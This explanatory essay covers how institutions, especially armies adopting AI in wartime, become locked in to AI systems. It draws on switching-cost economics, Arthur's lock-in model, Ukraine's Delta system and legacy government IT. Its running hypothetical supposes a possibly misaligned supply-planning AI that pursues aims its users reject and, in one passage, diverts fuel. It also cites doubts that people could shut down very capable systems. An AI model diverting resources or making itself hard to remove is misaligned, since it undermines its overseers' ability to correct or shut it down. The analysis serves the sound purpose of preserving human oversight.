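# Institutional dependence on AI systems and the cost of removing them

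## What it means for an institution to depend on an AI system

An institution depends on an AI system when it cannot stop using the system without seriously damaging its work. Dependence comes in degrees and has little to do with trust. An office can rely completely on software its managers distrust, because it no longer has the staff, forms and habits it once used to do the job.

The problem is starkest in war. Suppose two human factions are in conflict and neither has a clear advantage. One has a capable AI system that its leaders fear may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its users did not intend and would reject. They have no way to find out whether it is, but they are losing people faster than they can train new ones, so they start using it. It plans fuel deliveries, then drafts orders for field commanders, then runs payroll and rationing and balances the electricity grid.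 After the faction wins, it wants to remove the AI.

A faction that would have won its war without the AI could stop using it whenever it chose. If the AI decided a close contest, removing it may restore something like the old balance of forces, this time against what remains of the enemy or against a neighbour that stayed out of the war. The victor may even be weaker than it was at the start of the war, when it knew how to supply an army without the AI, because it may no longer know how.

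The scenario is hypothetical, but current work on conflict describes parts of it. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that long wars in fragile states may wear down institutions until AI systems substitute for people in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. They also suggest that the hope of a decisive advantage may push leaders into early deployments that constrain later ones. They call this the most speculative part of their analysis and add that the effect could shrink or reverse if AI assists human decision-makers who keep effective oversight.

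### The vocabulary of dependence

The faction's supply office can serve as an example throughout. Before the war, forty planners there worked out each week how much fuel, food and ammunition to send to each depot.

*Embedding* happens when an institution's work, software, rules and staffing come to presuppose a particular AI system. In the supply office it happens in small steps, none of which looks like a decision to depend on the AI. The AI produces the weekly plan, and the office rewrites its forms to suit the AI's inputs. A new rule bars convoys from leaving without a route number, which only the AI issues. Then the army, short of officers, reassigns most of the planners to the front. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes the peacetime version, in which companies and public bodies fit their processes, knowledge bases, tools, tests and skills to a specific AI model until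 switching providers becomes difficult and unattractive.

*Deskilling* is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided. A person can lose this ability through disuse, and an organisation can lose it by losing staff and training. Suppose six of the forty planners stayed to approve the AI's plans. After two years, they can no longer build a plan from raw stock counts, and the office has hired nobody who can. According to *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), delegation can also erode people's ability to evaluate outcomes. The six planners, whom a faction kept on because it did not trust the AI, may then be unable to tell a good plan from a bad one.

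A *switching cost* is everything lost or spent in changing how a task is done, including time, money, output and safety during the change. Economists often use a narrower definition. In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2005) says a switching cost exists when a buyer has made an investment specific to the current seller and would have to make it again for a new one. By that definition, the months that the supply office's clerks spent learning to label stock in the AI's format count, but its lorries and warehouses do not, because any planner, human or machine, can use them.

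*Path dependence* means that later options depend on the order of earlier choices, even small or accidental ones. Puffert's *Path Dependence* contrasts it with outcomes that follow only from current conditions, and *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) stresses that the decisive events may be long past and owe much to chance. Suppose one depot tried the AI in the first month of the war only because shelling had killed its staff. Neighbouring depots then adopted the AI's stock codes so that they could exchange goods with that depot, and the ministry adopted the codes because most depots already used them. If a different depot had lost its staff and chosen a different tool, the victor might now own a system it trusts. Pierson (2000) adds that the cost of switching rises markedly over time in certain social settings, a process that economists have also modelled formally.

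*Lock-in* is a state in which an institution keeps a system it would not choose afresh, because leaving costs too much. Write K for the value to the victor of keeping the AI, after subtracting for the danger that it is misaligned. Write N for the value of the best alternative once that alternative works fully, and S for the switching cost. Lock-in holds when

0 < N − K < S.

An institution is locked in to an AI system when an alternative is better, but by less than the cost of switching. If the alternative is worth 10 more, in whatever unit the institution uses, and switching costs 15, the institution keeps its current system. It would switch if the cost fell to 8, or if alarming evidence about the AI lowered the value of keeping it by 6. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) notes that lock-in is seldom absolute.

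Other writers use "lock-in" differently. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on the environmental risks of AI, treats it as a stricter form of path dependence, where a past choice effectively puts the alternatives out of reach. A reference article on FindLaw reserves the term for cases where people are stuck with something inferior even though they know of a better option and switching would not cost much. The victor would not meet that definition, since its switching costs are high. Puffert reports a related argument by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis that if the remedy costs more than it would gain, the apparently inferior outcome is the most efficient one available. So keeping a distrusted AI can be the right decision at the time, even for leaders who would never have knowingly put themselves in that position.

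A *legacy system* is an old system that an institution keeps in service because other work relies on it and replacing it is costly or risky. In the scenario, newer versions of the AI took over the planning long ago, but the first wartime version still runs the pumps at the fuel port because the pump controllers accept commands only from it. A victor that removes the AI from headquarters may find that it still runs the pumps at the port.

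A *fallback* is a working alternative, human or technical, that can take over if the institution withdraws the system. For example, a team that plans one province's supplies by hand every month is a fallback. Pre-war manuals do not qualify, at least until someone has used them to move fuel.

### Swapping the AI, returning to human work, or giving the function up

Removing an AI system can mean replacing it with another (a *swap*), having people do the task again (a *return to human work*), or no longer doing the task. These options have very different costs, and the choice can differ from one function to another.

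European financial regulation makes similar distinctions for ordinary technology contracts. The EU's rules on digital resilience, reproduced by Springlex (2022), require financial firms to have transition plans for moving a service from a supplier to alternative providers or back in-house. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets the template for a register of information that accompanies those rules. RegAlert's list of the template's fields includes separate entries for whether the firm could substitute the supplier, whether it could reintegrate the service, and what effect discontinuing the service would have. The parallel is imperfect because a bank can bring a service in-house and still run it on software, so reintegration need not put people back on the task.

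Replacing one AI system with another leaves the work organized as it was. The depots still send data and receive orders at machine speed, and nobody has to retrain forty planners. But the victor needs a second system of similar ability, which may be hard to find. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) finds that dependence on AI infrastructure locks a firm in less than dependence on packaged software does, partly because several providers offer comparable capabilities. A faction that won because of its AI probably had no such choice during the war, since the other side could also have bought any comparable system on the market. A comparable system may have appeared since then.

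Where a second system exists, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents could manage the whole change by translating data between formats, testing the connections, and running both systems side by side until the new one is stable. That would push switching costs towards zero where the labour of migration is the only source of lock-in. It would help less where the difficulty is coordination, for example where a hundred depot commanders must all start following the new system's orders on the same morning. The victor also has to decide which AI would do the migration, because the system with the most knowledge of the data is the one it wants to remove.

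Replacing the system with another AI may also fail to address the victor's reason for removing it. A different system can resolve a worry about one system's training or one supplier's loyalties, but not the worry that nobody can verify the aims of any system this capable.

A return to human work answers that worry, but it needs people with skills that deskilling may have destroyed. The job has also grown since people did it. Before the war, the office planned once a week. The AI replans every ten minutes and directs several times as many lorries, and the army has spread out its bases on the assumption that it always will. Even the original forty planners at their best could do only their old job, not the AI's. So a return to human work usually means a smaller or slower function, and the victor must also shrink whatever has come to depend on the AI's scale and speed.

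If the victor gives up the function an AI system performs, it needs no replacement and hardly any changeover, the period between the decision to remove a system and the point at which its replacement works fully. However, the victor loses the function and everything that relied on it for as long as it does without. That loss is well worth accepting for some wartime work, such as hourly forecasts of enemy morale, which nobody may miss after the war. Giving up rationing or the management of the electricity grid is out of the question.

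Replacing one AI system with another burdens an institution mostly during the changeover. Returning to human work may take years, and even then the institution will have permanently higher running costs or lower output.

### Right, means and affordability

To switch the AI off, the victor needs the authority to give the order, which a contract or a rival office could block. It also needs the technical means, which depend on control of servers, passwords and copies. Some writers on AI safety doubt that those means would work against a very capable system; *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for example, calls it a fallacy that people could simply pull the plug. In the scenario, the victor has both the authority and working technical means, so the remaining question is whether it can bear the consequences of switching the AI off.

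*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) observes that an organisation may keep its legal authority over an AI system and its physical access to it, and still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The paper does not treat this as inevitable, and names independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested transition procedures as ways to make intervention easier.

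A removal can be worthwhile overall and still be impossible to carry out. The inequality above compares totals, so it doesn't show whether the victor can survive the changeover. A removal might leave the victor much better off over ten years, but the victor can't go through with it if the army would run out of food in the second month. A household is in the same position if it would save money by moving to a cheaper city but can't raise the deposit.

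High switching costs also make it less useful to discover a problem. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) includes this effect in a model of companies that deploy AI. In the model, switching costs limit what a company can do about the problems its monitoring finds, so the vendor has less reason to fix them. Similarly, even if the victor's auditors proved that the AI had been diverting fuel, the army could do little about it while it depended on the AI for food.

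### The parts of a switching cost

A switching cost has at least five parts, and they come in different units.

- Money: the price of a new system or the wages and training of new staff, plus the expense of running the old and new arrangements together for a while.
- Time: the length of the changeover. It includes recruitment, training and testing and, on government or military networks, accreditation, which is official approval for a system to run there.
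- Lost output: whatever the institution fails to deliver while the new arrangement is slower or incomplete, and any shortfall that remains once it is finished. For the supply office this means tonnes of fuel and food that do not arrive.
- Errors during the change: mistakes that neither arrangement would make alone. The AI and the new planners might each promise the same fuel to a different depot, or a convoy might drive to a warehouse that the AI closed last year without telling anyone.
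- Exposure to rivals: what an enemy, a neighbour or a domestic opponent can do while the institution is weaker than usual. A company risks its customers in this period, and the victor risks the war it has just won.

The victor can trade some of these against others. Running both arrangements side by side costs more money and catches more errors, but it keeps the distrusted AI in place for longer. Cutting the AI off overnight ends that risk at once, but output falls steeply. Exposure to rivals depends heavily on the other factors, since a neighbour is much less tempted by an army on half rations for a week than by one on half rations for a year.

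An institution can go without some functions only briefly, however much money it has. The register that EU financial firms fill in includes a field that the European Banking Authority lists as the "recovery time objective of the function", the time within which a firm aims to restore an interrupted function. The victor could list such a time for each function. Payroll might wait three weeks, while fuel for hospital generators might wait two days. If the changeover for generator fuel takes six months, no amount of money makes the removal feasible unless a fallback can keep the generators fuelled for those six months.

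## How adoption in a crisis becomes hard to reverse

The same AI system could be much harder for one army to remove than for another, depending on how each adopted it. In peacetime, an army can compare suppliers, test the product, run it beside the old method for a year, and keep the old staff until the results are in. An army that is losing a war skips most of these steps because they take time. It therefore lacks what it would need to remove the system later: a second supplier, a record of the system's faults, and a manual process with people who can run it.

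Delta, the Ukrainian military's battle-management system, is the best-documented recent case of wartime adoption. It began in 2016 as a digital map that a volunteer group, Aerorozvidka, built for soldiers in the Donbas. *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the map grew into a family of applications for scheduling drone flights, streaming video, sending messages and spotting enemy vehicles with AI. Delta is an imperfect comparison for the AI in the faction's supply office, because people still make the command decisions, the Ukrainian state owns the software, and nobody is trying to remove it. But the ministry and outside researchers have recorded how it became embedded during the war.

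### Use first, approval later

Ukrainian forces used the Delta combat system in the defence of Kyiv in early 2022, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*. Formal approval came later, in stages. The cabinet adopted a resolution introducing Delta in February 2023, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Govt of Ukraine decides to introduce Delta system in Defense Forces*. The same decision let the ministry keep Delta on cloud servers abroad, out of reach of missiles. Delta passed a security check in July 2024, and the defence forces officially adopted it that August. An order on 6 August 2025 deployed it at every level, according to Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces*.

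An approval review has less power to stop a system that is already in heavy use. Almost three years into the full-scale war, Ukrainian drone operators were planning about 106,000 missions a month in Delta, according to CSIS. An inspector who found a serious flaw at that point could have demanded a repair but could hardly have told the operators to stop using the system.

Ukraine replaced the rules for approving Delta rather than waiving them. Earlier military systems had to meet 20-year-old standards. BRDO's *The Ukrainian DELTA combat system has successfully passed a cyber security check* (2024) describes how new legislation gave the ministry wider powers over digital systems before an outside firm tested Delta against standards that NATO countries use. BRDO, a Ukrainian policy organisation that helped with the legislation, called the result the removal of the "last key blocker" to expansion.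 A later check of more than 160 requirements found no deviations, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Independent assessment confirms DELTA remains compliant with all cybersecurity standards after scaling*. These checks covered information security and would not have shown whether an AI system had aims of its own.

Laws and software can also come to depend on each other. *Apps at War* (Arnold, Roller and Zhyvogliad, 2026) describes how Ukraine built two other military apps, Army+ for serving personnel and Reserve+ for people liable to call-up. Developers began the technical design in 2023 while lawyers drafted the legal reforms that would mandate what the apps did. This saved time, but anyone who later wants to remove such an app may have to change the law as well as the software.

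The United States has adopted some of the same habits, though no invasion forced it to. In January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". His AI strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He named accreditation, testing and contracting rules among the "blockers", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He described such barriers as operational risks in a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

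By May 2026 the military had cut the time it takes to bring a new AI supplier onto its secret and top-secret networks from 18 months or longer to under three months, according to newer suppliers in a Reuters story published by KSL as *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*. The story dates the speed-up to the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic that spring and does not attribute it to the January memo.

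Faster accreditation makes it easier for an institution to become dependent on an AI system and also easier to end that dependence. If any replacement needs 18 months of approval, the changeover takes at least 18 months, however good the replacement is. Cutting approval to three months would make some changeovers short enough for an institution to survive, though the replacement may be no better understood than the system it replaces. Faster accreditation doesn't help an institution return to human work, because human planners don't need software accreditation.

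### One supplier, because it is already there

In an emergency, institutions naturally choose a supplier whose system already works on their network. Slow accreditation strengthens this tendency, because the first company approved has no competitors on the network until a second is approved. Claude was in this position in February 2026, when it was the only AI model on the US military's classified systems. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), a senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive.

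Ukraine's drone purchases show that a crisis can also begin with too many suppliers. The government gave nearly 700 military units money to buy equipment without central approval, according to CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine’s Military Is Going Digital*, and a public marketplace came to list more than 550 types of unmanned system. Many of these did not connect to Delta. Units at war had no time to survey hundreds of manufacturers, so they often stayed with the ones they knew and missed products that may have been better. This disorder was one reason the ministry turned to common digital platforms. Its August 2025 order made Delta the "unified source for data exchange".

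Even after the order, the defence publisher Janes cautioned that it was unclear when the armed forces would fully integrate Delta or whether it would become their main command system. Kropyva, a rival that first caught on with artillery units, remained popular. For an institution worried about lock-in, a rival system is worth having even though two systems that only partly share data are a nuisance in battle, because it keeps some users practised in another way of working.

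### The old process stops, and its people move

A new system can run alongside an old process for a while, but someone has to do the work twice, and soldiers under fire reasonably resent this. In the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 150,000 digital reports*, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that drone crews no longer needed two paper reports, forms 5.31 and 5.32, because Delta now generated the reports from flight data. This saves crews work, but it also makes the record of each flight depend on Delta. If the army withdrew Delta, it would have to bring back both the forms and the chain of people who once collected them.

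Units then come to rely on the system for other work. Delta verifies the results of missions and calculates reward points for the units that carried them out. When it began doing this for supply runs by ground robots, 82 units joined and Delta verified 4,300 logistics missions in two weeks of December 2025, according to ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework* describes similar points for reconnaissance and reports that average monthly new users rose by 30% in the two months after the order. A unit that left Delta would therefore lose credit for its work as well as a map. CSIS found that some units had already built all their communication around Delta's messenger, despite its technical problems.

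Late in 2026 Delta expanded further into supply, and abroad. A new module called Order Desk helps soldiers coordinate deliveries to combat positions, according to the news agency Ukrinform in *У системі DELTA запустили модуль для координації військової логістики* (2026). In November Germany signed a letter of intent to use and help develop Delta. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine presents this as the first such arrangement in *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (2026). Each addition was sensible by itself, but also gives another group a reason to keep Delta.

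Staff moves are harder to trace in the Ukrainian sources, which count hours of work rather than people. Ministry officials told CSIS that, at the peak, the armed forces produced nearly 20 million paper requests a year and commanders spent up to 70% of their time on clerical work. Army+ took over much of this work. Commanders now use that time for other work, which their units have come to expect. The faction's supply office, by contrast, lost planners to the front, and recalling them would leave gaps in units that now rely on them.

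### Do wartime arrangements outlast the war?

Economists and historians have long asked whether the growth of government in a crisis outlasts the crisis. In *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961), Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman found that British public spending grew in steps between 1890 and 1955, with the largest at the two world wars. They argued that voters' idea of a tolerable tax burden holds spending down in normal times. A war pushes taxes far above that level and people get used to it, so when military spending falls afterwards, other spending takes its place. They called this the displacement effect. British public spending was about an eighth of national output before the First World War and around a quarter in the 1920s. Later statistical tests in other countries gave mixed results.

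Robert Higgs made a related argument about power in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the US federal government. He described a ratchet in which the public demands action in a crisis, the government takes on new powers, and afterwards it gives back only some of them. What remains can be a legal precedent, an office, or merely a changed idea of what governments may do. Franklin Roosevelt, for instance, closed the banks in 1933 under a 1917 law passed to control trade with wartime enemies.

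The War Production Board looks like a counterexample to the claim that wartime arrangements are hard to reverse. Roosevelt created it in January 1942, and it stopped the manufacture of civilian cars and decided who received steel, copper and aluminium. Harry Truman abolished it in November 1945, and the smaller agency that inherited its remaining work was gone within about two years. Federal spending fell from more than 40% of national output at the wartime peak to around 12% in 1948, not far above its level in 1940.

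Higgs could reply that the powers outlived the agency. When the Korean War began in 1950, Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which again let the president direct materials to military orders, and a version of the act is still in force. This supports the ratchet as a claim about authority. It doesn't show that a government cannot dismantle a wartime organisation, which is closer to what the victor needs to know.

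The board was easy to dismantle partly because it had never replaced the people who did the work. It told car companies what to make, but the companies kept their engineers, plants and managers, and they badly wanted to sell cars again. By contrast, the withholding of income tax from wages, which Congress introduced in 1943 to pay for the war, is still in place. Employers built it into their payrolls, and the Treasury came to rely on the steady revenue. An AI that advises forty working planners is more like the board, while one that has replaced them is more like withholding, because the victor would have no equivalent of General Motors ready to take the work back.

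### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The cases above show that some arrangements last, but they don't explain why all users could end up with a system that many of them disliked at first. The economist W. Brian Arthur built a simple model of this. He described it in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), and published the standard version as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989).

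In Arthur's model, two technologies compete to replace an outdated one. Two kinds of user, with opposite preferences, arrive one at a time in random order, and each must pick one technology and keep it. Each adoption makes that technology more valuable to the next user, because use brings experience and improvements. Arthur assumed that users cannot wait, since their old equipment has worn out and they cannot work without a replacement. That is a strong assumption in most markets, but it is about right for a depot whose staff died in yesterday's shelling.

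Suppose the depots in the faction's army must choose between the AI and a reformed system of planning by hand. Pressed depots, which are short of staff, prefer the AI. Cautious depots prefer planning by hand, which is worth 20 to them before anyone has adopted either, while the AI is worth 12. The gap is 8. Every adoption of either method adds 2 to its value for later arrivals, so a cautious depot chooses the AI when

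12 + 2 × (depots using the AI) > 20 + 2 × (depots planning by hand),

which simplifies to a lead for the AI of more than 8 ÷ 2 = 4. If nine depots use the AI and four plan by hand, the lead is 5. The AI is then worth 30 to the next cautious depot and hand planning only 28. It chooses the AI, which lengthens the lead, and every later depot of either kind does the same. Pressed depots have the mirror-image preferences, so hand planning wins for good if it gets 5 ahead.

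Until one method's lead is large enough to lock it in, each arriving depot moves the lead up or down by one, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. If both kinds of depot are equally common, each method has an even chance of winning, and lock-in takes 25 adoptions on average. This average assumes that a cautious depot follows its own preference at a lead of exactly 4, where it is indifferent between the methods. Someone who knew every depot's preferences but not their order of arrival could predict that one method would take over, but not which one.

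A crisis changes the mix. Losses at the front turn cautious depots into pressed ones, so more arrivals favour the AI. A web appendix, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, treats the model as a random walk and gives the general formula for the chance that each side wins. With the numbers above, where p is the share of arrivals that favour the AI and q = 1 − p, it reduces to

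chance that the AI wins = 1 ÷ (1 + (q/p)⁵).

| Arrivals that favour the AI | Chance that the AI wins | Average adoptions before lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 60% | 88.4% | 19 |
| 70% | 98.6% | 12 |
| 80% | 99.9% | 8 |

At 70%, nearly a third of the depots still prefer to plan by hand, but manual planning almost never prevails. Even if the crisis raises the share preferring the AI to 70% among only the first ten arrivals, and the mix then returns to even, AI planning still prevails about 84% of the time.

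Returning to manual planning becomes more expensive as the AI's lead grows. When the AI is 5 depots ahead, a bonus of just over 2 would persuade the next cautious depot to plan by hand. When it is 20 depots ahead, the bonus must exceed 32. Arthur concluded that small subsidies cannot revive a technology that has fallen far behind, while very large ones may lead everyone to adopt it instead. A ministry that wanted to keep both methods in use would do better to act early, when protecting a few depots could still be enough.

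Among other simplifications, the model assumes that users never switch after choosing a technology and that the gains from adoption never level off. Arthur noted that if the gains do level off, two technologies can share a market indefinitely. This may partly explain why Kropyva has survived alongside Delta, although an unfinished rollout would look the same from outside.

### Switching costs and political institutions

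In their survey of switching costs and network effects, Farrell and Klemperer consider customers who can change suppliers but must pay to do so. Suppliers know these customers will later be captive, so they compete hard at the start with low prices and generous terms, then recover the money once leaving has become expensive. The customer may come out about even over the whole period. A buyer in a crisis often pays the later price without having had the early discount, because it needs the system within days and doesn't hold an auction or insist on an exit clause.

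Network effects can give early choices more influence than later ones. Puffert uses the example of railways, where a track gauge becomes more valuable to one line as more of its neighbours use it. The AI's stock codes also become more valuable to a depot as more depots use them. In a war, the first depots to choose are likely to be those in the worst trouble, and their choice sets the standard for depots that had time to think.

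Pierson argued that political institutions are harder to change than markets. A firm with a poor product loses customers to its rivals, but a ministry rarely has a rival. Officials learn slowly because they often can't tell whether a policy has failed, or why. Politicians focus on the next election or reshuffle, while the benefits of a costly reform may arrive years later. People who write rules also tend to make them hard to change, partly to bind their successors. Those who gain authority under an arrangement can use it to protect the arrangement.

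Most of this also applies to a faction that wins the war, except that during the war it has an enemy that exposes the AI's errors. If the AI sends fuel to the wrong place, the enemy exploits the mistake within days. Wartime pressure also improves the system quickly. Delta's developers, for example, added more than 40 features in 2022. After victory, the supply office becomes an ordinary ministry that uses a system built for war, and nobody outside it can expose a bad plan. The faction may therefore notice the AI's errors more easily during the war, when it can't risk giving the system up, than afterwards, when it might be able to.

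### Whether people foresee lock-in and escape it

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have been the most persistent critics of this literature. They began with its standard example, the QWERTY keyboard. Arthur had cited a report that the rival Dvorak layout was 35% faster. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they argued that the evidence for Dvorak was weak and came partly from August Dvorak himself. They also cited a US government test from the 1950s that found no advantage in retraining typists. If Dvorak is not much better, QWERTY's survival needs no special explanation.

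In their general argument, Liebowitz and Margolis separate three situations. In the first, history determines which option people use, but the options are about equally good. In the second, people choose reasonably given what they know and regret it later. In the third, people end up with the worse option even though a better one was known and within reach at the time. Only the third is a failure that someone could have corrected, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare. If a better technology would be worth much more than the cost of switching to it, its owner can make money by getting people to switch, for example by lending equipment, cutting the opening price or paying for training. Users can also look ahead and refuse to join something they expect to regret.

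Some entrenched standards have been replaced. In 1886, railway companies in the American South converted more than 11,000 miles of track to a new gauge in about two days, after months of preparation. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on a single Sunday in September 1967, four years after parliament voted for the change. Arthur opened his 1983 paper with the example of which side of the road people drive on.

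Defenders of the path-dependence view, including David, reply that the third category is defined so narrowly that the definition alone settles the question. An institution can be stuck with something bad for decades without anyone having rejected a change that was clearly worth making. Arthur noted that foresight can also make matters worse, because users who expect a technology to win adopt it sooner, which helps it win. A depot commander who thinks the AI's codes will become standard adopts them now, even if he would rather plan by hand.

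War weakens several of the ways out of lock-in that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on. Nobody can wait for a better product, and the owner of a safer system can't easily lend it to an army under blockade. The faction's leaders may adopt a system knowing it will be hard to remove, because the alternative is defeat. Under the three-part scheme, that adoption isn't a mistake, but it would be a mistake to pass up easy precautions, such as leaving one quiet province to plan its supplies by hand.

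An army can coordinate a switch to another system more easily than a market can. A general can order every depot to change its stock codes on the same morning, which solves the coordination problem that keeps separate buyers from switching. Orders do much less to offset the other source of increasing returns in Arthur's model, the experience that builds up through use. If the AI has improved over three years of planning while the hand method went unused, staff ordered to return to the hand method will find it as it was three years ago, or worse.

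The Pentagon's recent conduct gives some support to Liebowitz and Margolis. The same January 2026 memo that attacked approval rules also told programme managers to require modular designs, so that another company could replace a component without the original contractor's help. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, which it said would help it avoid "vendor lock". Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said it would have been irresponsible to rely on one company, according to AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. Officials therefore tried to keep their options open, but they reached the agreements only after the dispute with their main supplier had begun, and they had a large commercial market to turn to.

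Modular software and faster accreditation were meant to make it easier to swap one company's AI for another's. They won't produce people who can still plan by hand, and a faction that distrusts every system capable of doing the job needs those people.

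## How software, data and routines grow around an AI system

Even if its old planners came back, the victor would have to replace more than the AI model (the trained program that produces the supply plans). Over three years of war, the supply office has built up instructions, data, software and rules around the model, and most of them work only with it. Removing the model would break them in different ways, and different people would have to repair them.

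### What fails when the model goes

When technicians switch off the model, the plans stop, and nobody in the office can fix this because only an AI developer can supply another model. Commercial software has a mild version of this problem whenever a company retires a model that other people's programs call over the internet. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied thousands of these cases in code published on GitHub. An estimated 82% of the changes away from a retired model came after the shutdown date. Many of the programs may have been idle by then, since two coders who read a sample classed only 40% of the late changes as repairs to a live product.

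Longer notice greatly reduced the share of changes that came late. Only 13% were late when OpenAI gave a year's warning before closing one service, compared with 89% for models that Anthropic retired with 60 to 114 days' notice. Where programmers named the new model, only 8% had switched to another company's. Most had switched to a newer model from the same company, which would not help a victor that distrusts everything the company makes.

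The office can keep its prompts, the written instructions it gives the model, after removing that model, but a new one may interpret them differently. *Prompt Migration* (2025), a case study of a business search product called Tursio, cites OpenAI's warning that prompts tuned for other models might not work immediately with GPT-4.1, because it followed explicit instructions more closely and inferred fewer unstated ones. If the old AI inferred that hospitals get fuel before barracks, so nobody ever wrote the rule down, a more literal replacement could treat them alike. It would be up to the six remaining planners to notice, and they may no longer be able to. They may also misjudge the cause. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) notes that testing a new model is difficult because the results depend on the combination of model and prompt.

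The work grows when the model is also an agent, meaning that it uses other programs to do things such as book lorries. In Kim's data, the median change added 6 lines of code where a program only sent prompts, 63 where it used agents, and 693 where the owners had trained the model further on their own data.

The data feeds continue, but in a form that suits the old AI. Depots report their stock in its codes and leave out whatever it could infer. Depot clerks and database engineers can fix this, but only slowly. When the US tax agency, the IRS, modernised the data in its main system for individual taxpayers, it had to settle details as small as whether Social Security numbers contain dashes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024).

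Programs that an AI system wrote can keep running after it is removed, but changing them can be difficult. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) reports tests in which AI agents, using four leading models, built on earlier changes to a program. The agents tended to succeed less often when another agent had made the earlier change than when a human had, though this varied with the model and the task. Standard measures of code quality did not explain the gap well, and the clearest sign in the code was a subtle drift in its behavior. The tests did not cover human programmers working on agents' code. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites one comparison in which AI-written code had 63% more "code smells", or signs of poor design, and another study that found hidden dependencies in such code. Programmers who took over this code after the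 AI was removed would have to learn it before they could repair it, without being able to ask the AI that wrote it.

Other offices' systems also read the AI's plans. Payroll takes drivers' hours from them, and the fuel port uses them to schedule tankers. The IRS's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* describes a real example, a machine-learning program that screens tax returns for fraud and sends data to other systems in the agency. The owners of such systems can repair them only after noticing the problem. In about 8% of the genuine migrations that Kim's coders examined, the program had hidden the model's failure from its users. One program that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. If a port system reused last week's plan without alerting anyone, the failure could be just as hard to spot while ships waited on the plan.

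Each approval applies to a particular system, so a replacement needs new ones, which only the accrediting authority can grant. The ministry must also replace the rule that no convoy may leave without a route number from the AI.

Some rules also depend on the AI's speed. Because it replans every ten minutes, the army lets hospitals keep two days of generator fuel instead of the ten they used to keep. If forty people planning once a week replaced the AI, a hospital could run out of fuel and lose power between plans, even if the planners did their job well. Ministers can change the rule in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build the extra tanks and find the fuel to fill them.

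### Why machine learning entangles more than ordinary software

Programmers use the term *technical debt*, which Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992, for the extra work that building something quickly creates later. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on experience at Google to argue, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, that machine-learning systems build up more of it than ordinary software does.

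Engineers can rewrite the tax calculation in a payroll program without affecting the rest, as long as the new code follows the same written rules. Institutions use machine learning where nobody can write down all the rules, so engineers replacing a model have no complete description to follow. A model also combines its inputs, so changing one alters how it uses the others, an effect Sculley and colleagues called "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

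Suppose the fuel gauge at one depot reads 5% high and the AI has learned to allow for it. A new system that doesn't correct the reading will send that depot too little fuel. If someone repairs the gauge before the changeover, the old AI will send too much. The office may also have trained a second model to correct the AI's mistakes in snow, and that model is useless without the AI.

Hidden users make this worse. Teams under deadline pressure use whatever output is easiest to get, often without telling the people who run the model. Standard programming tools can trace which pieces of code depend on one another, but Sculley and colleagues found that similar tools for data were far less common. They also estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code, with the rest being "glue code", which moves data in and out and tends to tie the system to one package.

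Modern language models have reduced some of this dependence. They accept ordinary text, so an office can often send the same request to a different model, and the median change in Kim's data affected two files and added 14 lines. For a simple use, such as drafting letters to depots, a swap might take an afternoon. But few of these programmers seem to have checked whether the new model worked as well as the old one, since only 4.5% of their descriptions mentioned a set of tests. Only about 3% of the changes were to programs that already had software for switching between models, and the owners of those programs acted no more promptly than others.

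### What old government systems show

Governments have a much longer history with computer systems that they wanted to replace and couldn't. *Information Technology* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, lists the 11 old systems most in need of modernisation out of 69 that agencies put forward. The 11 are 23 to 60 years old, and eight of them use outdated programming languages, such as COBOL and assembly language, which fewer and fewer people can write. The oldest belongs to the Defense Department, which had no plan to modernise it. Some of the 11 process taxes, and others control dams and power plants, according to GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025).

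GAO made a similar list of ten systems in 2019, and agencies had finished modernising three of them by February 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services expected its system to take another decade, and the Department of Homeland Security had no completion date, as FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems* (2025) reported.

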